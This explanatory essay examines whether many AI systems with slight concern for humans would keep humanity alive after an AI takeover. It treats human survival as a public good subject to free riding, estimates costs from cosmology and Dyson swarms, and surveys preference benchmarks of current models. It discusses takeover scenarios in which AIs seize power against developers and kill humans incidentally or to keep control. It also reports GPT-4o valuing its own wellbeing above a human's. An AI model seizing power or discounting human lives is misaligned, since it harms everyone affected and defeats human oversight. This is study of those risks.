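# Would many AI systems that each care slightly about humans keep humanity alive?

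## What does it mean to call human survival a public good among AI systems?

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what would happen to humanity if AI systems came to hold nearly all power. Some expect that systems with no concern for humans would kill everyone, mostly as a side effect of industry so large that it makes the Earth uninhabitable. A common reply is that AI systems would probably care at least slightly, and that this would be enough because keeping a few billion humans alive would take a tiny share of what the systems own. People on both sides tend to speak of "the AI", as if there would be only one. If there are many, they may face a problem familiar from economics, in which each system leaves it to the others to provide the resources, and humans may die even though many of the systems would rather they lived.

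### The scenario

Ryan Greenblatt describes the starting point in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. In his scenario, AI systems that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power on Earth, and they did not get it by making and honouring deals with humans. Humans therefore have no force to threaten with, no wealth, and no labour that the systems need, so their survival depends on what the systems want.

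Greenblatt sees three main ways humans could die in this situation. The systems might kill people to gain or keep power. They might actively want people dead, or want to alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing them. Or they might kill people incidentally, by boiling the oceans or stripping the biosphere for energy and material. Greenblatt thinks very slight concern for humans would do little to prevent deliberate killing. It could matter a great deal for incidental killing, because the systems gain little from it and even a small reason to avoid it might be enough.

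Residual concern is a small positive weight that an AI system gives to human welfare among much stronger aims. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, suggested measuring something close to it by the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want. He made the suggestion in a comment under Nate Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). The shares discussed were tiny, a millionth or even a trillionth. In the scenario, some AI systems have residual concern and others have none. The scenario leaves out, as Christiano did, systems with spite towards humans or other strong preferences against their survival.

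### Public goods and free riding

A public good benefits everyone who values it, no matter who provides it, and one party's enjoyment of it does not reduce what is available to others. The economist Paul Samuelson formulated the theory mathematically in 1954, drawing on about 75 years of work by Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers.

Two people sharing a flat face a small version of the problem. The economist Theodore Bergstrom calls them Cecil and Dorothy in his UC Santa Barbara lecture notes, *Public Goods and Private Goods*. Each spends some money on private things, but they share the flat's space, so Dorothy benefits from a bigger living room whether or not she helped pay for it. Suppose each extra square metre adds £10 to the monthly rent, and Cecil would pay up to £6 a month for one more square metre and Dorothy up to £7. Together they value it at £13, which is more than it costs,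 so both would be better off if they took it and paid £5 each.

They will not take it if they decide separately. Each extra pound of rent that Cecil pays gets him space worth 60 pence to him, and each extra pound that Dorothy pays gets her space worth 70 pence to her, so neither pays more. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no party gains by changing only its own choice. Each would be glad for the other to pay, which is free riding, or leaving others to pay for a good that one also values. The result is underprovision, because the flat stays smaller than the one they would choose together.

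Bergstrom uses the Samuelson condition to determine how big Cecil and Dorothy's flat should be. They should add up what each would give up for a little more space and compare the total with the cost of that space. As long as the total is larger, they should choose a bigger flat, stopping where the two are equal. *Public good*, a reference sheet for students from Claremont McKenna College, explains that the valuations are added because everyone has to share the same quantity. Buyers of bread, by contrast, can each weigh their own appetite against the price and take home different amounts. Someone who decides alone about a public good makes the same calculation as a buyer of bread, comparing the whole cost with only his own benefit.

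An underprovided public good may still be provided in part. Cecil and Dorothy do live somewhere, and either of them would pay for the first few square metres without the other's help if they would otherwise be homeless. The two-party model in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* has four possible equilibria: neither party contributes, both do, only the first does, or only the second does. The outcome depends on how much each party wants the good and what else it could do with the money.

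### Why human survival fits the definition

Ten AI systems that each slightly prefer that humans go on living are in a similar position to the flatmates. If one system sets aside the land and energy that humans need, all ten preferences are satisfied. One system's benefit doesn't reduce another's, and the system that provided the resources can't exclude the others, because their preferences are satisfied as long as humans are alive.

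In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor define a moral public good as something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it personally. One of their examples is the relief of poverty in distant countries. They point out that people have sometimes funded ordinary public goods by at least partly excluding those who did not contribute, but that this method fails completely for moral public goods. Everyone would rather pay a share than go without the good, but would most like the others to pay for it.

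The term comes from *Moral public goods* (Christiano 2020), which describes a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble has the income of 10,000 peasants and cares about all the peasants together as much as about himself. Christiano assumes that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so a coin does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble. But a noble cares about any single peasant only a millionth as much as about himself. Giving a coin away is therefore worth only a hundredth as much to him as keeping it, so he keeps it. If a tax took a coin from every noble, the peasants would receive a thousand coins, which each noble would value at ten times his own loss. Every noble would vote for the tax, even though none would give a coin on his own.

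AI systems with residual concern for humans would be rich, numerous and slightly benevolent, much like the nobles. Humans would lack even the peasants' small income. The Samuelson condition adds up what each party would give up, so humans, with nothing to give up, would add nothing to the total, even though they value their own lives far more than any AI system does. Efficient provision is therefore the best that the AI systems could do for themselves by acting together. If all of them combined would give up less than it takes to keep humans alive, letting humans die would be efficient in the economist's sense.

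The term "public good" fits human survival well only if two conditions hold. First, each system must care whether humans survive, whoever brings that about. A system that merely refuses to kill humans itself can satisfy that preference while others kill them. Second, the systems must want roughly the same outcome. Soares, in his reply to Christiano, argued that there are a great many ways to "satisfy the preferences" of weak agents and that most of them would not leave humans alive and well. If two systems have incompatible versions of human welfare in mind, the money one spends does not buy what the other wants, so they do not share one public good.

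### Survival, comfort and the future

Arguments about whether humanity would "survive" conflate very different outcomes. One is bare survival. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt mentions that AI systems might destroy the biosphere but keep humans in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. (He counts the scan as death if the person would object to it on reflection.) In a better outcome, people live comfortably, with food, housing and a livable environment, perhaps on an Earth that the systems have left largely alone. Greenblatt expects preserving the Earth to take more resources than shelters, and shelters more than software, but he thinks even preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the systems will eventually control.

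Another question is who decides what happens to the rest of the solar system and the galaxies beyond it. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares was mainly concerned with a large share of that future. He feared that AI systems would fill the universe with something bleak, in which nobody, human or otherwise, has any fun. Christiano agreed that handing over the universe is a serious matter, but he disputed the further suggestion that AI systems would care so little about humans that they would use them for raw material. Soares acknowledged that if an AI system devoted a trillionth of its resources to people's preferences in precisely the right way, the humans now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubted that the resources would be used that way.

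Residual concern will not secure humans a large share of the future if, for example, a system devotes only a billionth of its resources to human welfare. Such slight concern might plausibly be enough to keep humans alive or give them comfortable lives, and the free-rider problem affects both outcomes. If the AI systems contribute too little, every human could die, or humans could survive in shelters even though the systems together would have been willing to support a living planet.

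### Nobody pays, or one payer is enough

Christiano suggested that many AI systems that each care slightly about humans might still fail to keep them alive. He had put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and later in the same thread he attributed less than half of this to indifference to humans. The other causes he listed included "AI caring a bit but failing to coordinate to avoid killing humans", conflict during the takeover, preserving humans taking surprisingly many resources, and spite. He did not say how the coordination failure would happen or give a separate probability for it.

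Greenblatt imagines several AI systems in an industrial race, unable to coordinate, where any system that tried to keep humans alive would lose a substantial fraction of its resources. He gives roughly a 20% chance that slight motivation would not be enough, a figure that also covers systems too impatient to accept any delay and systems that never get round to such a small priority. The race problem differs somewhat from free riding. A system in a close race may be unable to spare the resources to protect humans, however the other systems treat them, whereas a free rider has the resources but hopes that another system will protect humans instead.

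Participants in a 2024 LessWrong discussion, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, disagreed about how the presence of many AI systems would affect concern for humans. One argued that as AI systems build further AI systems and compete for resources, tiny amounts of concern will gradually disappear unless the systems learn to coordinate early. Another replied that a system with some concern for humans can still put long-run power first, so competition need not eliminate it, and was optimistic that AI systems would coordinate before anyone boiled the oceans. A further comment suggested that coordination itself might remove concern for humans, and that a large group of uncoordinated systems would be more likely to include a few that still cared.

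Having a few AI systems that care about humans is promising only if those few can keep humans alive by themselves. Suppose there are a thousand systems, and keeping humans alive takes one unit of resources. If each system values human survival at a hundredth of a unit, their valuations add up to ten units, but no system would contribute the whole unit alone. If the others contribute nothing, no system gains by contributing part of the unit either, so there is a Nash equilibrium in which no system contributes and humans die. Now suppose 999 of the systems care nothing for humans and the last one values their survival at two units. Total concern is four fifths lower, but humans live because that one system values their survival at more than the unit it has to contribute.

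These two cases correspond to opposed conjectures about a world of many AI systems. The first is that when concern for humans is spread thinly across many systems, each waits for the others to act and none does. The second is that a single system with enough concern and resources will keep humanity alive whatever the others do, so each additional system makes it more likely that such a system exists.

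## How little would it cost AI systems to keep humans alive?

The argument that slight concern would be enough depends on a low sustaining cost, meaning the resources needed to keep humans fed, housed and in a livable environment when nobody attacks them. Protecting them from hostile AI systems is a separate cost. Christiano estimated the sustaining cost in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, another post by Soares. He guessed that killing humans would increase AI systems' resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, so sparing them would cost about that much. For comparison, he noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist.

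### Why sparing humans means going more slowly

Soares argued that even an indifferent AI system would kill humans, partly because the biosphere contains energy it could use. Quoting from memory, he said that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight collected over a day. Even if that were true of the planet's whole surface, burning the biosphere would yield less energy than the Sun emits in a thousandth of a second.

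Christiano called the biosphere's energy a rounding error and thought the main downside of keeping humans alive was delay. If AI systems expanded their industry as fast as possible, the waste heat alone would ruin Earth's climate, so they would have to slow down to keep the planet livable. Drescher (2026) calculated in *Welfare Biology and AI* that waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would warm the planet by about 0.7°C. That much heat is roughly a hundred times humanity's present energy use. Industry that grew much beyond this would have to move into space or overheat the planet.

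Christiano guessed that the delay would be "more like a month than a year", or hours or days if progress is very abrupt, as Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects. Greenblatt similarly estimates in the Redwood Research essay that it would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. He considers this delay the largest part of the cost. Preserving Earth, the most demanding of his three options, would still take under a billionth of long-run resources, and the least demanding, keeping people only as software, might take about a trillionth. Both men offer these numbers as rough guesses, and neither derives the length of the delay from a model of how AI industry would grow.

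### What a month costs

A length of time can be converted into a share of resources because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Distant galaxies are receding, and each will eventually be too far away for a spacecraft leaving here to reach, even at nearly the speed of light. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) put the present limit at 16.5 billion light years, and about 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance.

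The radius of this sphere shrinks by about one light year every year, or one part in 16.5 billion. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so it shrinks three times as fast, by about one part in 5 billion a year, or about three galaxies. A month's delay therefore reduces the volume by one part in 60 billion (1.7 × 10⁻¹¹), which is well within Christiano's range. A billionth corresponds to a delay of five years, and a trillionth to about two days.

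The loss is a tiny share of what remains, although a quarter of a galaxy contains more than ten billion stars. The share would still be tiny if the delay were much longer than the guess of a month. If AI systems had to wait a century, they would lose one part in 50 million. Ord, writing about human civilisation, concluded that there was no need to rush, and that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. He found that the proportions stay about the same for spacecraft travelling at 2% to 100% of the speed of light.

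Ord's calculation assumes the standard cosmological model. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the limit at the same distance and notes that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it. The calculation would not hold if the universe's expansion stopped accelerating. An AI system that never left the solar system would still lose a similar share by waiting a month, because the Sun has about five billion years left and a month of its output is also about one part in 60 billion of its remaining output.

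### What Earth's sunlight costs

People who discuss what AI systems would give up by sparing humanity often use sunlight as their example. AI systems might surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's light. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) explains that Freeman Dyson, the physicist who proposed it, meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits, not a solid shell. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg described a swarm built from Mercury's material that could power the launch of probes to other galaxies. The swarm would intercept nearly all sunlight at Mercury's distance from the Sun, so Earth would freeze.

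Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would mean giving up less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area πR², where R is Earth's radius (6,400 km). The disc lies on an imaginary sphere of area 4πd², where d is Earth's distance from the Sun (150 million km). It therefore covers R²/4d² of the sphere, which is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

But Earth moves. Over a year its disc sweeps out a band right round the sphere, with width 2R and length 2πd. The band has area 4πRd and covers R/d of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. This is one part in 25,000, nearly 100,000 times the share covered by the disc. (Drescher, who gives both figures, mistakenly converts the larger one to one part in 100,000.)

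A swarm needs the larger gap only if it keeps the whole band empty all year, including the parts that Earth won't pass for months. Drescher's alternative is to give the collectors sensors and thrusters so that each moves aside when it would block Earth's light. That reduces the lost area to the smaller figure, but makes the collectors heavier and slower to build. Keeping the band empty would also take some engineering, because any object that orbits the Sun freely crosses the plane of Earth's orbit. Collectors could stay out of the band only by steering or by using the pressure of sunlight to hover.

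Both figures treat the Sun as a point, as one commenter noted under *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* on LessWrong (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). But the Sun is over 100 times as wide as Earth, and light reaches Earth from its whole face. To keep the whole face visible from Earth, a gap at Mercury's distance would have to be more than half as wide as the Sun. A gap that size moving with Earth would cover about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm, and a permanent band of the same width would cover about 0.7%.

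A swarm just inside Earth's orbit could avoid this with a much smaller gap. Mirrors could also relay light to Earth, as a participant in *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* suggested. Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so the relay would use little more than that fraction, whatever the shape of the swarm.

A swarm also has to radiate away the energy it uses, and this infrared could overheat Earth even if Earth received its normal sunlight. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that a partial swarm of silicon panels at about twice Earth's distance from the Sun could generate 4% of the Sun's power while warming Earth by less than 3°C. With a more extensive swarm, Earth would need temperature control. One LessWrong commenter proposed directing the infrared away from Earth or shielding the planet from it, but did not estimate the resources required.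 So 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is a minimum. But for AI systems that go on to use other stars, even the Sun's whole output would be a tiny share of their resources, since Ord estimates that at least 10²¹ stars are within reach.

### The billionaire's $77

AI systems would not necessarily spare Earth just because doing so would take a tiny share of their resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), in response to people who favour rapid AI development and argue that superintelligent systems would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He used the example of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had $170 billion. The share of the Sun's light that falls on Earth corresponds to $77 of that fortune, yet Arnault will not send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it. If he spent the money on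 an expensive cookie, his wanting the cookie would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would.

Some LessWrong readers objected that Arnault does give money away, around $100 million by one count. Others replied that he gives it to causes he has chosen, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, rather than to any stranger who asks. Another reader preferred an analogy in which Arnault takes over your small company, makes it vastly more profitable, and is asked to keep paying you the $77 a year you used to earn from it. Most people would expect him to agree. The objections are about whether AI systems would have any reason to single out humans, rather than how many resources it would take to keep them alive.

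The argument that AI systems would spare humans because doing so takes few resources has two versions, and Yudkowsky's analogy defeats only the first. The first is that the small amount needed is reason enough to expect systems to spare humans. The second is that, because so little is needed, a slight concern for humans is enough. Suppose sparing humans takes a share c of a system's resources, and the system would give up at most a share w to have them live. It will spare them if w is greater than c. Yudkowsky's point is that if w is zero, humans die however small c is. Christiano's is that if c is one part in 60 billion, a system with a w of one in a billion will spare them. He added that a preference of the same size against human survival would be just as decisive.

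Yudkowsky does not dispute that keeping humans alive would take few resources. He notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all human bodies together need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight falling on Earth. He asks why the solar system would even need to be large if an AI system wanted to keep people alive. He and Christiano disagree mainly about how likely it is that w is above zero.

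### What raises the price

The calculation of one part in 60 billion assumes that an AI system values having a galaxy in ten billion years as much as having it today. Suppose instead that the system is impatient and values everything 10% less for each year it has to wait. It would then lose nearly 1% of what it values by postponing its whole future by a month, about 500 million times the share of galaxies lost. Even with a discount rate of about a thousandth of a percent a year, it would lose one part in a million. Greenblatt lists impatience among the reasons why slight concern might fail, although he thinks impatient systems would also be less interested in taking over and more willing to make deals with humans.

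With some aims, even a patient AI system would have to give up a lot to keep humans alive. One of Christiano's examples is a system that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. No number of distant galaxies would compensate such a system for leaving Earth to humans.

How much AI systems would give up to keep humans alive also depends on the timing. At first they have only Earth, and the land, power and materials that humans use are a substantial part of what is available. Human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, about 7% of Ord's figure for humanity's present power use. A commenter under *On Eating the Sun* argued that the real sacrifice for AI systems would be not turning Earth into an industrial site straight away. Leaving Earth its sunlight would require a sacrifice only later. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, as Drescher describes it, construction takes 31 years, and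 Earth's sunlight hardly changes for the first 27.

Ord's estimates of the power available at each scale show how quickly the share falls as the systems expand:

| Power available | Share that Earth's sunlight takes | Share that 8 billion human bodies take |
|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | all of it | 4 in a million |
| The Sun's whole output | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| The Milky Way's starlight | 5 × 10⁻²¹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ |

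The last column counts only the energy that bodies burn. Growing food and running shelters would take considerably more, but not enough to matter once the AI systems can use the Sun's energy. Systems that expect to reach that stage can treat the early sacrifice as a brief delay. A system that is unsure it will get there, or that needs every resource now, would be making a much larger sacrifice. One LessWrong commenter imagined an AI system willing to pay a dollar for your survival while the economy around it is rapidly taking Earth apart. In that scenario, air, food and a protected habitat would be expensive manufactured goods that a dollar would not buy.

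The delay happens once, but upkeep continues as long as humans exist. Drescher notes that a swarm designed to spare Earth would begin to block Earth's light as collectors failed and drifted, unless something maintained them. The AI systems might also need to guard humans, since Soares had argued that humans could build another superintelligence and that killing them would be easier than watching them. Carl Shulman replied in the same discussion that several superintelligent AI police officers per person would use little energy compared with human bodies.

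Greenblatt is more worried that such a small task would never get done. People and organisations are bad at pursuing very minor goals that need very few resources and have little to do with their other work, because just attending to them takes effort. He thinks AI systems carrying out a huge industrial expansion might do better, and considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely.

All these estimates are shares of what the AI systems own together. If a thousand systems have equal resources and one provides all the upkeep, it gives up a thousand times the share in the table from its own resources, which would still be very little once they have the Sun. But no system can take on the delay alone, because if one slows its industry to keep Earth livable and the other 999 carry on, the planet still overheats.

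## Would AI systems care about humans at all, and in a way that helps?

If keeping humans alive takes so few resources, their survival depends mostly on what the AI systems want. Christiano thinks such systems could well want humans to live, at least slightly. Soares thinks they probably won't, or that they will want something for humans that humans would hate. The two debated this in 2023, and most later discussion builds on that exchange.

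### The case for slight kindness

Christiano used "kindness" in a narrow sense, to mean caring whether weak beings that already exist get what they want. He began with humans, the only example we have of a highly intelligent mind. People kill cows only to get something they care about, and would not do it for an arbitrarily small benefit. He thought humanity would use far more than a millionth of its resources to satisfy the preferences of whatever weak beings existed. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90% sure that an AI system would use less than a trillionth, a million times less than humans, and he could not see what justified so much confidence.

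His second argument was that human values are a jumble of partly independent preferences that differ between people and within each person. If AI systems' values are a similar jumble, each preference is another chance for them to include some kindness. Training would put little pressure on that kindness, because selection eliminates traits that hurt performance, and a willingness to spend a trillionth of one's resources on the weak would barely affect it.

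One objection to generalising from humans is that people ask whether AI will be kind because humans happen to be kind, and a species with other quirks would ask about those instead. Christiano replied that this objection would be fair if he had predicted that AI systems would like art. But any species about to build a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI was going to kill it, so the question does not arise from human peculiarities.

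Yudkowsky traced human kindness to accidents. For example, our ancestors needed to trade favours, were not clever enough to keep exact track of debts and kinship, and used their own feelings to understand other people. Christiano thought a list of ten such causes made kindness look less like a fluke, since other minds would have their own lists of causes. Developers, for example, train AI systems to imitate people, who are often kind, and reward the systems for seeming kind. He took more seriously the argument that developers might train the kindness out, because they keep training AI systems as the systems become smarter, whereas evolution shaped human values while humans were still fairly stupid. But he thought this would happen only if kindness were a real handicap in training.

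### Kindness that goes wrong

Soares doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish become beings that understand friendship. He guessed that people who met a young alien species would also teach it about friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted. A tiny budget for helping weak beings can therefore go entirely to a related goal that the helper prefers. An AI system might set aside a trillionth of its resources for humans and spend it all on creatures that resemble humans but appeal to it more.

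He also argued that "satisfying the preferences of weak agents" could mean many things. A system might grant every wish, and only the most careful people would survive what they wished for. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences included letting the baby grow up.

Christiano answered that when people try to help someone and find that the person hates it, they usually try something else. Wanting to help often includes respecting autonomy, which does not require a complete theory of what the other party would want after ideal reflection. Another participant pointed out that a helper who is unsure what aliens want can leave them alone. Soares replied that people might welcome each step and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. But the discussion moved him slightly towards expecting an AI system to keep existing humans alive but warp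 them, rather than kill them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, worried that an AI system might begin with some concern for existing beings and lose it by thinking harder. He compared this to people who stop believing in sky gods and no longer do anything for them, but don't feel that they have abandoned any of their values. Greenblatt thought most humans would still want, after reflection, to spare beings that did not want to die. But that claim is about humans, and Habryka's point was that minds which start with similar ideas of kindness could end up with very different ones.

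Yudkowsky and Soares restated the narrow-target argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* distinguishes an AI system that has all of humanity's values at a low weight from one that has only some of them. The first might eventually devote a few resources to human flourishing. The second might not, because its other preferences would distort any small preference about humans. Even people who love nature might remove parasites that eat their hosts alive, and an AI system that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too. It might decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or digitise everyone and leave them in a simulation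 where the first person to master the controls becomes permanent dictator.

Several of these outcomes are dreadful, but people are still alive in them. The examples are therefore much better evidence that few ways of caring lead to a wonderful future than that few ways of caring keep humans alive. Yudkowsky and Soares do make the second, stronger claim in a footnote, where they call even a small enclosure of happy humans unlikely because they expect AI systems to be so strange. Christiano disputes that expectation.

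### When other aims involve humans

A system might care about humans in the right way and still harm them for the sake of something it cares about more. In the LessWrong discussion of whether AI systems would be "slightly nice", one participant accepted that people spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal welfare, but argued that they spend far more on meat, cheese and eggs, and that the animals would be better off if people had no interest in them. How humans fare would therefore depend on the combined effect of all the system's aims that affect them.

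People farm cows for what cows' bodies provide. AI systems that had taken over would not need human bodies or labour, so the comparison works only if their aims involve humans for some other reason. Training could give them such aims, because humans feature throughout it. Another LessWrong commenter listed slight aims that an AI system might have for Earth, such as growing the economy, curing cancer, maximising obedience to the law or creating plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. Pursuing any of these to the limit could kill everyone. The commenter asked why, if slight aims are strong enough to save humans, the bad ones wouldn't be strong enough to kill them.

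Greenblatt replied that a system could do something drastic to Earth and still keep its people alive elsewhere using few resources. In the Redwood Research essay, he gives an 8% chance that AI systems' active wishes to kill or drastically alter people would cause many deaths, and a 4% chance that they would cause extinction. He suspects that an AI system that thought its values over would end up caring about something less specific than the condition of the particular humans now alive. That is in tension with the hope for residual concern, which is also an attachment to the humans now alive. Greenblatt would answer that respecting the wishes of whoever exists is a fairly natural aim, unlike wanting to remake them in some particular way.

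### A slight preference is not a slight share

The calculation in the previous section compared the share of its resources a system would give up for humans with the share needed to spare them. A commenter under Greenblatt's essay objected that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a small share on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

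A reader of the Redwood Research essay offered numbers that show how much this matters. Suppose an AI system loses one point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use for its own purposes. The reader thought such a system would slow its expansion to avoid killing people. But consider its two options:

- It expands at once and kills all 8 billion humans, which loses it 8 billion points.
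- It waits a month and humans live. By Ord's figures it loses about a quarter of a galaxy, or more than ten billion stars, which is over 10 trillion points.

The system kills everyone even though it cares about humans. It would give up 8 million stars to save them, but that allows a delay of only about half an hour.

Whether a system spares humans depends on how it values additional resources. Let R be its total resources, c the share it loses by sparing humans, and v the fixed value it places on their survival. If it values each additional unit of resources equally, it spares humans only when v is greater than cR, so the more resources it expects to have, the less likely it is to spare them. If extra resources instead matter less the more it has, so that the total value of its resources rises with the logarithm of R, losing a small share c reduces that value by about c, however large R is.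 The system then spares humans whenever v is greater than c. If c is one part in 60 billion, a v of one in a billion is more than enough.

Greenblatt accepted that a preference for human survival could be swamped in this way, but said he would not count that as caring enough. By slight caring he means a willingness to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources when the choice actually arises. He also accepted that systems concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would probably not spare humans, but noted that people are not like that, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter replied that caring in proportion to one's wealth describes humans and parliaments well, but poorly describes AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever scores highest.

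AI systems could still care about humans despite this objection, but their concern would have to take a particular form to help. Christiano's argument from messy values only partly supports expecting that form. An AI system with a mix of preferences might give each one a small share of its resources, but it might equally settle on one ranking of outcomes and devote everything to the top one.

### Putting numbers on it

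In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive. He gives a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that one exists and is enough. He also gives a 30% chance that the systems would have a much larger motivation and devote over a thousandth of their resources to it, which would probably be enough even where a small one was not. After further adjustments, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone. Including other causes of death, he puts the chance of human extinction after an AI takeover at about 25%.

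The 85% includes motivation from rewards that outsiders might offer. These outsiders could be aliens the systems might one day meet, or distant parties they never meet but might bargain with by predicting each other's choices (known as acausal trade). When asked, Greenblatt guessed that 60% of the motivation came from such trade and 40% from the systems' own concern.

Residual concern means only the systems' own concern for humans, and Greenblatt later estimated it separately. He gave about a 35% chance that AI systems would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. The reader with the star example was far more pessimistic, giving 10–15% for any motivation and only 1% for preferences acquired in training. The reader argued that developers who could instil real concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover too. None of these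 figures comes from a model or from data, and Greenblatt calls his essay low-effort notes. The figures are useful mainly for showing where the two disagree, which is much more about whether the concern would exist than about whether it would be enough.

### What present-day models will give up

Nobody can test the AI systems in the scenario, but researchers have measured how language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, weigh lives against other things. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a widely used method. The researchers asked models to choose one outcome from each of many pairs, then found the values that best explained the choices. For each good, they fitted a curve in which value rises with the logarithm of the quantity. They used these curves to calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another.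 OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

These rates depend heavily on how the question is worded. When a LessWrong contributor reworded it, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker, and its smaller version chose saving lives over receiving $30 in more than 99.9% of cases. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) had five models make such choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad order hardly changed between settings, but the rate at which a typical model traded money for lives nearly doubled from one setting to another, and rankings within the category of human life were among the least stable. A twofold difference is small compared with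 the range of guesses about how much AI systems would care, which spans many orders of magnitude. The logarithmic curves are more relevant to the budget-share objection, because they suggest that models' stated preferences have the diminishing returns needed for slight concern to protect humans. It is unclear whether this would hold for resources on the scale of galaxies.

A model can also prefer an outcome without working harder for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave seven models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. The outcomes included saving lives of people of a given nationality or religion. Judges who had not seen the offers preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The models could do better, since work done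 under a plain instruction to try hard won 77% of comparisons. They did worse work when winning would fund something obviously harmful, but their own rankings of good outcomes did not motivate them.

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models acting as managers will give up a target to avoid harming people, such as causing minor injuries to farm workers. The models avoided the harm between 7% (Qwen-3-8B) and 96% (Claude Sonnet 4) of the time. But Claude Sonnet 4 also gave up its target 87% of the time when the harm was only to cheap, replaceable objects. Much of what looks like concern for people may therefore be a general reluctance to choose anything described as damage.

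*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment to the argument that slight care would be enough because keeping humans alive would take few resources. It had nine models drive tractors to harvest corn in a simulated field. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, usually for 2 units of fuel from a tank of 208. Fuel never ran out, and the model that harvested the most corn killed almost no animals. When the instructions said that the crew would be scored partly on its morality, without mentioning animals, five of the six reasoning models with comparable results drove over fewer than 6% of the animals they met. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, drove over 39%, but only about 4% when the researchers removed four lines about driving mechanics from the instructions.

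When the instructions left out the line about morality, all six models drove over at least 84% of the animals. Three drove over every animal, even though about a fifth of the detours would have used no extra fuel. As in Yudkowsky's example of the billionaire, the models did not make a sacrifice just because it was negligible. They could evidently treat an animal's life as worth some fuel, which supports Christiano's view that training on human writing leaves some kindness behind. But they mostly did so when their instructions raised the subject of morality, and after a takeover no human would be writing the instructions. The test also can't show whether a system would give up a billionth of its resources, because a detour usually used about 1% of a tank.

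Tests of newer models have not settled the question. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* covers several 2026 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but it ranks people, companies and countries against each other and doesn't measure what a model would sacrifice for any of them.

Two other studies offer evidence about whom later AI systems might care about. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) tentatively suggests that language models give less weight than people do to species as such, and more to mental capacity. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied how models treat other AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 showed more apparent concern when the recipient was a larger model, and when helping took less away from its own work. The second result fits the argument that slight concern could be enough if helping humans takes few resources. Giving weight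 to mental capacity favours humans over animals now, but it would not favour them over superintelligent AI systems.

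## How do the efforts of many AI systems combine to decide whether humans survive?

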